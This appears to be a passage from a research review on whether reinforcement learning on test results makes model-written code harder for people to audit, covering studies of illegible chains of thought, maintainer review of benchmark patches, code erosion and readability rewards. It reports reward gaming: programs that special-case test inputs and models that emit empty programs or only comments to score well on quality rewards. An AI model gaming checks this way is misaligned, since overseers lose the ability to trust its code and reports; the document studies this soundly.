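In *Re:Form* (2025), Yan, Che and colleagues trained models to write formal specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that can prove that code meets its specification. None of the models' programs contained comments after fine-tuning, and only 2% did after reinforcement learning. This looks at first like direct evidence of lost readability.

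The models' code lacked comments because Yan and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples without any. The researchers wanted the models to work without explanations in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the number of comments, but the new ones were useless. Some broke the program's syntax, others appeared after the end of the program, and in one the model wrote that the program prints "Hello World!".

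The reward came from the verifier rather than from tests, but the verifier didn't score explanations either. The experiment shows that a model that has learned to leave out comments may not start writing useful ones under such a reward, but not that the reward removes comments from a model that already writes them.

Code with fewer comments may not be less legible. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood a small game they had built with coding agents. Those whose main file was shorter and had a smaller proportion of comments understood their game better. This is only a correlation, and people who understood their game well may have kept its code tidier. But it is a reason not to treat the number of comments as a measure of legibility.

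### Unreadable reasoning and readable answers

Many current models write a long chain of thought, or working text, before their final answer. Developers often train these models with rewards for correct answers, so the chain of thought is trained under much the same conditions as the solutions in the mathematics experiment. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility was worse on harder questions.

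In the same study, cutting off reasoning at a set level of illegibility reduced accuracy by 53%. The garbled text may have helped the models find the answer, or the models may have just needed to reason for longer, since stopping any chain of thought early can lower accuracy.

The study's exact results are unreliable. A language model, rather than people, scored legibility. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that OpenAI models have produced illegible reasoning, but describes how this was difficult to reproduce with open models and the limitations of using a language model as the judge. For R1, much of the gibberish seems to have come from how one provider ran the model. R1 wrote far more legible reasoning and answered more questions correctly through another provider. The study also didn't compare the same models before and after training, so it can't show that rewards for correct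 answers caused the problem.

Where reasoning becomes harder to read but final answers do not, one explanation is that other training protects the answers. Developers use imitation and human ratings to make answers pleasant to read, and may train the reasoning much less in this way. If so, code should stay readable as long as this other training covers it. That coverage could be uneven, because raters may read a short function in a chat answer closely, but few will read every file that an agent changes in a large project.

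Another explanation is that a model uses its chain of thought to work out an answer, so unusual text there may help, or at least do no harm. By the time it writes the final answer, most of the work is done, and odd phrasing brings no advantage. If so, the mathematics solutions became harder to read because the model had nowhere else to do its working. A model that reasons before it programs can do that work in its chain of thought, so its code may resemble the readable answers more than the unreadable reasoning.

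If other training protects the code's readability, long training on tests alone should eventually reduce it, even if the model reasons first. The code should stay fairly readable if the separate reasoning is what protects readability. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the same model on tests with and without a reasoning phase, and asking people to audit the programs.

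### The missing experiment on code

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on test results alone and then measured how well people understood its code. The nearest older attempt is in the appendix by Wen and colleagues, but its evaluators could run the programs, and the study is disputed. The newer training experiments measured other things, such as repetition, type errors or speed (Jing and colleagues).

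Other research has similar gaps. Of the 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Kadam also knows of no direct measurement of whether long-winded reasoning leads to long-winded code. Even in mathematics, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which builds on the work of Kirchner and colleagues, leaves large-scale human evaluation to future research.

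Kirchner and colleagues took all their measurements on one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, so the claim that training on tests makes code harder for people to audit is an inference from those results. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical sorting program that sacrifices clarity for efficiency, and they list coding among the areas where they would like to repeat the work.

Code will probably behave differently. The mathematics grader checked only the final number, so the text before it could become gibberish without losing the reward, whereas a single nonsensical line in a program can make it fail every test. Repetition is also less useful in code, because writing the same function three times rarely makes it more correct, while solving a word problem three times may catch an arithmetic mistake.

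Other parts of a program that tests don't check, such as names and comments, can still become less readable. Any loss of legibility in code would therefore probably resemble the tangled courier function, which was valid and worked but was slow to check, rather than the garbled mathematics. It would be harder to notice because the program wouldn't look obviously broken.

If the mathematics result carries over to code, the loss of legibility may be concentrated in the hardest tasks. A model could still write clear code for routine requests while its code for the problems it often gets wrong becomes harder to audit. An average readability score over mostly easy tasks could miss this.

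## How readable the code of current models is

Studies of finished models can show how good their code is, but not which part of training caused that quality. Code that passes its tests is often of poor quality, but the models that pass the most tests tend to write the cleanest code.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code) for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the patch resolves it. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported how many of these patches the projects' maintainers would accept. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

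The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them.

After the adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points, and maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the patches that passed.

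Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. When a maintainer saw that a passing patch didn't fix the issue, the code was readable enough for them to find a fault that the tests missed. METR didn't measure how many faults the maintainers overlooked. Rejections for quality are closer to complaints about readability, but a patch can break a project's conventions without hiding anything from an auditor.

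Test scores and code quality did not always improve together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

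METR does not conclude that models are unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen over time, but the trend was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since then.

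### Code that agents extend themselves

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, but problems with structure may appear only after a model has built on its own code several times. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and extends the program it wrote earlier. It doesn't see the tests or its previous conversation, so it has to work from the specification and the existing code.

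In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, search for code structure, apply fixes automatically, and finally handle three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues scored the code in two ways. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function $f$ has a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity, $\mathrm{CC}$, with its lines of source code, $\mathrm{SLOC}$:

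$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)}$$

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with } \mathrm{CC} > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 12, 4 and 3 and lengths of 36, 16 and 16 lines. Their masses are 72, 16 and 12, so erosion is 0.72. Splitting the largest function into two with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the code became easier to check. The tangled courier function also scores zero, because its complexity is only 2.

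Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code}}{\text{all lines}}$$

The wasteful patterns come from 137 hand-written rules, and a line that matches several of them counts once.

Erosion rose from the first checkpoint to the last in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard library, but the last handled seven options by hand, with two nearly identical branches for each and no helper function for the repeated logic. A reviewer would have to check all fourteen branches for small differences.

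For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, and verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. It rose about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled commit in a typical repository.

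The comparison is imperfect. The agents wrote programs from scratch in at most eight steps, while many of the repositories are large and have had years of review. In a small program, one overgrown function can hold most of the mass. A checkpoint also adds a whole feature, whereas a commit may change only a few lines, so some difference in speed is to be expected.

Poor structure did not noticeably stop the agents from completing the next step. The correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, though eroded code was slightly more expensive to extend. If erosion barely affects whether a model's next change passes, training models on longer episodes, so that they have to build on their own untidy code, may do little to reduce erosion.

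Prompts made a large difference to how eroded the code was at the start. When one prompt listed wasteful patterns and told the agent to avoid them, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human repositories. The model could evidently write less eroded code but didn't do so by default. However, it passed every test at only 18 checkpoints, down from 29. GPT 5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 with no drop in the number of checkpoints passed, so the loss isn't inevitable. In most cases, the code still got worse with each checkpoint at about the same rate as without the prompt.

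### Successive models from the same developer

Models from the same developer probably have more in common than models from different developers, so they are slightly better to compare. This table shows Orlanski and colleagues' results for two series of models.

| Model | Checkpoints where all new tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
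| GPT 5.4 | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The newest model in each series solved more checkpoints than the oldest, but OpenAI's code became much cleaner while Anthropic's became slightly worse. These scores therefore don't consistently rise or fall as models get better at passing tests. METR's maintainers had preferred the quality of Anthropic's patches to GPT-5's, so the ranking of developers can also depend on the model generation or how quality is measured.

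OpenAI's improvement did not continue steadily. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page gives GPT 5.6 Sol an erosion of 0.658. GPT 6 Astra scored 0.559 at a very high effort setting and 0.701 at a medium one, though the two runs also used different versions of OpenAI's coding tool. Since one model's scores can differ this much, small differences between models may mean little.

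### Human and agent code as a base for the same task

Static scores can't show whether code is harder to work with. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this for human and agent code in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. The agent's version had to pass the project's existing tests without already solving the task. The same model then attempted the task twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version.

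The experiment covered four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer later tasks when it started from agent code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop in success rate, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which involves longer changes across several files. On average, the success rate fell by about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

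Each combination ran only once per task, so some of the differences are noise, but noise should favour both starting points about equally. The attempt on human code succeeded in 64.3% of the 454 cases where only one attempt did.

The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors. Some agents added a check that rejected certain inputs, or returned an empty value where the human code raised an error. A language model attributed 20.6% of the failures it examined on agent code to these changes. The complexity and length of the starting code did not explain which attempt succeeded. The unnecessary checks in the courier function are similar to the input checks these agents added. A reward for passing tests could encourage such checks, but Patel and colleagues did not study how the models were trained.

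Differences in clarity may not explain the whole drop. The tests for the later task came from the original project, so they may pass only if the code reports errors exactly as the human version does. Models may also have seen the human code during training, since it comes from public repositories.

Only models attempted the later tasks, so the experiment measures how hard the code is for models to build on. In the *Echoes of AI* trial, people made the later changes, and their speed did not differ significantly overall whether the original code was written with or without AI help.

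Agents' code also becomes more complex over longer sequences of changes. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* evaluates agents on 963 successive changes to six Python repositories. Even when agents passed the functional tests, they added more cognitive complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than human developers did.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

In real projects, developers can review and correct what a model writes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over time. This method removes the effects of stable differences between projects and of trends that affected all of them.

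Adoption raised the number of static analysis warnings by about 30% and total cognitive complexity by about 42%. The analysis adjusted for the number of lines of code, so bigger codebases shouldn't be the whole explanation. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. This gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

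The researchers identified adopters by Cursor configuration files in their repositories, so they could not tell how much each team used Cursor or which model it chose. Projects in both groups may have used other AI tools. Teams that adopt an agent may also begin to review code less carefully or take on more ambitious features. The estimate covers any such changes as well as the code the models wrote.

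Agents also differ widely in practice. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 proposed changes from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working in the same repositories. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. An average for "AI code" can therefore hide large differences between agents.

### Stronger models write cleaner code

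The best evidence against a general conflict between passing tests and clean code comes from Kadam's October 2026 comparison of thirteen current models. Correctness was each model's pass@1 on programming contests held after 1 July 2026. On other tasks, analyzers counted maintainability issues per thousand lines, and a language model judged the code from 1 to 5. Here are six of the thirteen:

| Model | Contest pass@1 | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score |
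|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 4.30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 4.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.3% | 24.3 | 4.12 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 3.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 3.55 |

Across all thirteen models, those that wrote correct code more often also tended to have fewer issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher scores from the judge (0.90). If test-based training had made the strongest models' code much worse than other models', these correlations should be very different.

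The pattern holds without the three models that scored below 30% on the contests, with correlations of −0.93 and 0.88. Stronger models also did not get their lower issue rates by padding their code with harmless lines. Opus 5.5's solutions averaged 31 lines and 0.67 issues each, compared with 45 lines and 1.31 issues for gpt-oss-120b.

However, two measures can be highly correlated even when one changes only a little as the other changes a lot. Opus 5.5 solved more than three times as many contest problems as gpt-oss-120b, but its code had only 27% fewer issues per thousand lines.

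Kadam also scored every program, correct or not. Weaker models write more incorrect programs, and if those tend to be messier, they could produce part of the correlation even if all models' correct programs were equally clean. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found major differences between models in complexity and maintainability warnings even among correct programs. Incorrect programs therefore probably don't explain all the differences, but this finding doesn't show that stronger models' correct programs are cleaner. Kadam also cites a preprint from the analyzer company Sonar that found no direct correlation between models' pass@1 and the number of issues in their passing programs.

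Smaller models don't always follow the pattern. In *PreMaQ* (2026), a study of four models that can run on a local computer, larger models were more often correct, but neither size nor correctness predicted which model wrote the most maintainable code. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) found that, among open models, Qwen passed style checks less often than others despite its strong test results. Stable-Code 3B solved only 0.7% of the tasks but passed 83.2% of the style checks. Very simple code can satisfy an analyzer without solving the task, so a high style score means little for a model that rarely solves the task.

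### The pattern in larger projects

Kadam found similar correlations when the same thirteen models worked as agents on whole projects. Correctness on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository-level tasks, correlated at 0.91 with scores on FrontierCode and at −0.97 with erosion on SlopCodeBench. Both results are weaker evidence than the size of the correlations suggests.

FrontierCode tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A patch has to work to score well, so stronger models would score higher even if all the models' code were equally readable. Kadam also reports how often each model's patches were correct before any deduction for quality, which lets us separate correctness from quality. The deduction was 10% to 14% of the correctness rate for the three strongest models and 8% to 15% for the three weakest. By this measure, the stronger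 models wrote more working patches, but not cleaner ones. The weakest models solved few tasks, so their figures are imprecise.

The erosion result conflicts with other measurements. Kadam gives Opus 5.5 an erosion of 0.33, while Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives it 0.700 on the same benchmark. Differences in how the two ran the model might explain the gap, but both figures can't describe its typical code. Across the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, the correlation between erosion and the share of checkpoints solved was only about −0.47, and it was close to zero without GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. The finding that stronger models write cleaner code is therefore fairly well supported for short programs but uncertain for larger ones that agents build over time.

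### Why comparing models cannot isolate the effect of training

Even a perfect correlation between correctness and cleanliness would not show that training on tests leaves code readable. Training by imitation and training on human ratings can also encourage a clean style, and the strongest models probably receive more of both, as well as more training on tests. They also differ from weaker models in size, data and reasoning time.

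Suppose a weak model's code has 29 issues per thousand lines and a strong model's has 21, and that both would have had 30 without training on tests or training for style. Training on tests might have added 2 issues to the weak model's code and 5 to the strong model's, while training for style removed 3 and 14. Or training on tests might have removed 1 and 7, while training for style removed 0 and 2. Both accounts give the same totals, even though training on tests adds issues in the first and removes them in the second.

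The same problem affects the evidence of poor code. Rejected patches, eroded programs and rising complexity create real problems for the people who maintain software, but none of these studies compared a model's code before and after training on tests. Models could have learned to write this way from human code, or developers could have caused the problems by giving vague instructions.

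## What happens when readability is rewarded

Researchers can test how a reward affects a model's code by changing the reward during training. Comparing finished models can't separate that effect from the effects of other training. Several experiments have rewarded clean or simple code as well as passing tests. The models learned to write code that scored much better for cleanliness or simplicity, usually with little measurable loss of correctness. It is less certain that people find the code easier to check, because most of these experiments graded it with the same tool that supplied the reward.

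### Adding a score or setting a gate

The simplest method adds a quality score to the test score. Yao and colleagues used

$$r = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

where $t$ is the share of tests passed and $q$ is 1 if a static analyzer finds no problems and 0 otherwise. A program that doesn't run gets −1. Robeyns and Aitchison used

$$r = 0.2f + 0.3t + 0.5q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

where $f$ checks the format of the answer and $W$ is a weighted count of the problems that several analyzers find. A low-severity problem counts as 1, a medium one as 2.5 and a critical one as 10. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* similarly converts the score from Pylint, a common Python analyzer, into a reward between 0 and 1.

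When a readability score is added to the test score, a clean program that fails can score higher than a slightly untidy one that works. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, a clean program that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has two low-severity problems scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. A tidy function that returned each parcel's weight as its price would fail all four courier tests, but it would still outscore that working program if the analyzers found no problems in it.

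A gate prevents this by counting quality only if the program passes its tests. For example, a program with quality score $q$ could earn $0.5(1+q)$ if it passes every test and nothing otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only when the resulting code is correct.

The table compares the two designs for a group of four programs, using the same quality score. The advantage is the GRPO quantity from the first section, and a positive advantage makes the model more likely to generate that program.

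| Program | Added score | Advantage | Gated score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, no problems | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.35 |
| Passes, two problems | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
| Fails, no problems | 0.70 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Fails, two problems | 0.37 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.96 |

Both designs give the highest reward to a clean program that works, so a model that can easily write such programs should learn to do so under either design. An added score is riskier on tasks the model rarely solves, because points for tidiness are then the only part of the reward it can reliably get.

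Robeyns and Aitchison's results fit this reasoning. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems and compared training with and without the quality score.

| Model | Quality score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

Only the weakest model became less correct. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference could be partly chance.

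A gate has drawbacks too. If none of the programs for a task pass, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from that task. A gate also can't exclude wrong programs that the tests miss, so a program that special-cases the test inputs can get the quality reward as well.

Either design changes what happens on easy tasks. When all eight programs in a group pass, a reward for tests alone has no effect on the model, but a quality score still pushes it towards code that the analyzer rates highly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the push can be strong even when the difference in quality is tiny. If seven programs score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the last one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. Giving readability a small weight therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect, and a trivial quirk of the analyzer can affect training as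 much as a serious problem in the code.

### Analyzer rewards and correctness

Yao and colleagues compared three rewards in the same training setup: tests alone, the analyzer alone, and both. For maintainability, the analyzer was MyPy, the type checker described earlier. These are the results for the smallest and largest models on 519 programming tasks.

| Model size and reward | Passed tests | Passed type check | Passed both |
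|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, tests alone | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion, analyzer alone | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion, both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion, tests alone | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7 billion, analyzer alone | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

For the larger model, adding the analyzer raised the share of programs that passed the type check from 15.0% to 92.3%, with no change in correctness. The 3-billion-parameter model's correctness fell by 0.6 percentage points, well within chance. Rewarding tests had barely changed how often programs passed the type check, which left room for a large improvement with no clear loss of correctness.

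Rewarding security lowered correctness more. On the general security tasks, adding the analyzer reduced the smallest model's correctness from 73.2% to 58.5%, while the two larger models lost 2 to 3 points. On the database tasks, the largest model's correctness fell only from 87.1% to 85.9%, a difference of one task, and the share of its programs free of SQL injection rose from 5.9% to 100%. The sharp drop in security after training on tests alone was therefore avoidable.

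Yao and colleagues observed that the quality reward levelled off earlier in training than the test reward. In one example from the database tasks, the model learned to write a safe query before a correct one. A model can apply the same safe pattern to every query, but it has to work out the right answer separately for each task.

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on maintainable reference solutions did not work as well. It raised the model's type-check rate to 86.9%, but correctness fell from 59.0% to 52.6%.

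These experiments show that models can learn to satisfy a type checker and still solve the tasks. They provide weaker evidence about legibility, because tangled code can also pass a type check.

### Preferences between working programs

Researchers can also train the model on pairs of programs to prefer the more readable one in each pair. If both programs pass their tests, the training needs no separate rule that code must pass before its readability counts.

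Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, collected 120,833 working solutions to programming problems, some by people and some by models. For each problem, they paired the solution with the lowest cyclomatic complexity with the one with the highest, which gave 3,392 pairs. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. If $y^+$ is the preferred program, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_0$ the starting model, the loss for a pair is

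$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred program gains on the rejected one.

However, the preferred program can become less likely, as long as the rejected program's probability falls further. Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.3, the rejected one with 0.2, and a third, which appears in no training pair, with 0.5. Changing these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 reduces the loss to zero. If the third answer is a broken program, the model fails more often than before, even though every program in the training data worked.

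Before this training, 30.0% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's working solutions were simpler than the reference solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) alone raised this share to 63.2%. Fine-tuning on the preferred programs instead raised it to 96.2%, and adding DPO afterward raised it to 97.6%, so most of the gain came from imitating simple programs.

Fine-tuning on simple programs did not make the model worse at solving problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 20.8% of the test problems in at least one of five attempts. Afterward, it found a solution that was both correct and simpler than the reference for 22.8% of them, so it solved at least that many. Fine-tuning on programs chosen for correctness raised the share solved to 27.0%, so choosing programs for simplicity instead may still lead the model to solve fewer problems.

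Yin and colleagues used cyclomatic complexity both to choose the pairs and to measure simplicity, but it is a poor guide to readability. The courier function that looks up the four test answers in a table has no branches, so its complexity is 1, the lowest of all the versions. All the versions pass the four tests, so this method would choose the lookup table as the example to follow. Thorough tests would exclude it, but the method could then choose the tangled version, since its complexity is lower than the plain version's.

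Reward models can learn preferences that are harder to express as rules. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 pairs of programs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models score code on five criteria, including a combined criterion for readability and maintainability. Many of the pairs come from changes that developers had merged on GitHub, where the newer version is presumably better. The researchers found that existing reward models were much less reliable on other criteria than on correctness.

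Unlike tests, a reward model can score code that is difficult to run on its own, such as one file from a large project. Paul and colleagues mainly evaluated their reward models by how often they chose the preferred program in a pair. This measure doesn't show what a code-writing model would learn from their scores, since training would push it toward programs that score well for the wrong reasons.

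Paul and colleagues also note that developers of code models have mostly relied on rewards from running programs and have largely avoided training for other qualities, partly because it is difficult to optimize a language model for several goals at once. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available. These sources cover published methods, and the largest developers may use rewards they haven't described.

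### A comparison at equal cost

Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation also compared ten techniques for improving code under controlled conditions. One was reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward for programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings. Kadam applied it to two of Google's open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The second uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

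The trained models' code had 13.6 and 14.9 fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than the original models' code. But Kadam drew one program per task from the original models and four from the trained ones, keeping the best of the four. To choose it, a ranker first checked the programs against the public example tests and then preferred those with the fewest and least serious analyzer findings. Kadam also applied this best-of-four selection to the original models to separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

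| Model and measure | Original, one program | Original, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| 26B, issues per 1,000 lines | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| 31B, judge's score (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| 26B, judge's score (1–5) | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

More than half of the reduction in issues came from choosing among four programs, without any training. Training removed another 6 to 7 issues per thousand lines. The number of issues per program also fell, from 0.64 to 0.43 for the larger model and from 0.73 to 0.52 for the smaller one, so the trained models did not lower the rate by padding their code.

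Measures that the reward did not use improved much less. Training made no detectable difference to cognitive complexity, and only the smaller model's judge score rose by more than chance would explain. Two people rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on the five-point scale than best-of-four from the original models, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

Kadam did not train a model on tests alone, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding the analyzer to the reward. Yao and colleagues did compare rewards with and without an analyzer, but they used older and smaller models.

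### Why the choice of benchmark matters

Kadam's training seems to make models less accurate on some problems but not on others. The table compares one program from each original model with the best of four from its trained version.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 96.1% → 88.3% | 89.2% → 92.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.9% → 79.8% | 77.1% → 77.5% |
| Contests after 1 July 2026 | 27.7% → 28.1% | 23.0% → 22.8% |
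| DeepSWE | 15.5% → 13.7% | 10.2% → 10.3% |

Only two of these changes are larger than the margin of error. The larger model's accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, but rose by 9.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Whether cleaner code appears to lower or raise accuracy therefore depends on which benchmark a researcher uses.

HumanEval+ is probably the less trustworthy of the two for this purpose. Its problems were public long before these models existed, so the models may have seen the answers in training. If so, changing how a model writes could disrupt memorized solutions without making it worse at programming. The original model also solved all but six or seven of the problems, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. Kadam's data can't separate these explanations.

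The readability reward is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. Asking the same model to plan before coding, without any training, lowered its HumanEval+ score by 10.5 points. It is also unclear whether training contributed to the gain on LiveCodeBench, because best-of-four alone raised the original model's score by 4.4 points and the remaining 5.4 are within the margin of error.

Compared with either a single program or best-of-four, none of the ten techniques detectably changed accuracy on contests held after 1 July 2026, which neither model could have seen. The margin of error is about six points, so a loss as large as the one on HumanEval+ would probably have shown up, but a loss of two or three points, which would matter to some developers, could easily have gone unnoticed.

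### Selecting programs instead of training on a reward

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B, judging each on its main target, whether readability, speed or security. Ten of the techniques train the model, and the rest use methods such as prompts, analyzer feedback or several cooperating agents. Only CodeChain, which has a model revise its own code in smaller modules, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error. Another 22 did worse than best-of-n, and the differences for the remaining 43 were within the margin of error. With 66 comparisons, chance would likely produce one or two apparent wins.

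Of the 66 techniques, 51 improved on a single program by every measure of their target that Kadam examined. Their inventors' claims of improvement can be true even if sampling a few more programs would have worked as well.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to training because best-of-n used about four model calls per task, while most of the trained models used one. None of the ten training techniques beat best-of-n on every target measure, but three beat a version that used two calls. A developer pays for training once but pays to generate extra programs on every request, so training could be the better choice for a heavily used model even if the code is no cleaner.

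The main measure of readability was the Pylint score, which gives best-of-n an advantage because the ranker also uses Pylint's findings to choose programs. Best-of-n scored 7.69 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for a single program and 8.18 for CodeChain.

The apparent effect on correctness again depended on the benchmark. On older public problems, 58 of the 66 techniques scored below a single program. On LiveCodeBench, 44 scored above it, and on the fresh contests, 57 did, though those gains were mostly small.

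Best-of-n can also make code less correct. On both Gemma models, drawing more programs eventually lowered accuracy on HumanEval+'s hidden tests, while the number of maintainability issues kept falling. The ranker checks correctness using only the public examples, so drawing more programs raises the chance of selecting one that is clean and passes those examples but is wrong.

### How models game readability rewards

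A model rewarded only for code quality can score well by writing no code, because an empty program has no faults. In early experiments with such a reward, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to write empty programs or only comments. Kadam cites another case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells (patterns that suggest poor design).

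This collapse doesn't always happen. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the analyzer alone still passed 56.5% of its tasks, slightly fewer than before training, while the smallest model fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. A capable model may find a clean working program about as easily as a clean useless one, but such a reward doesn't favor the working one.

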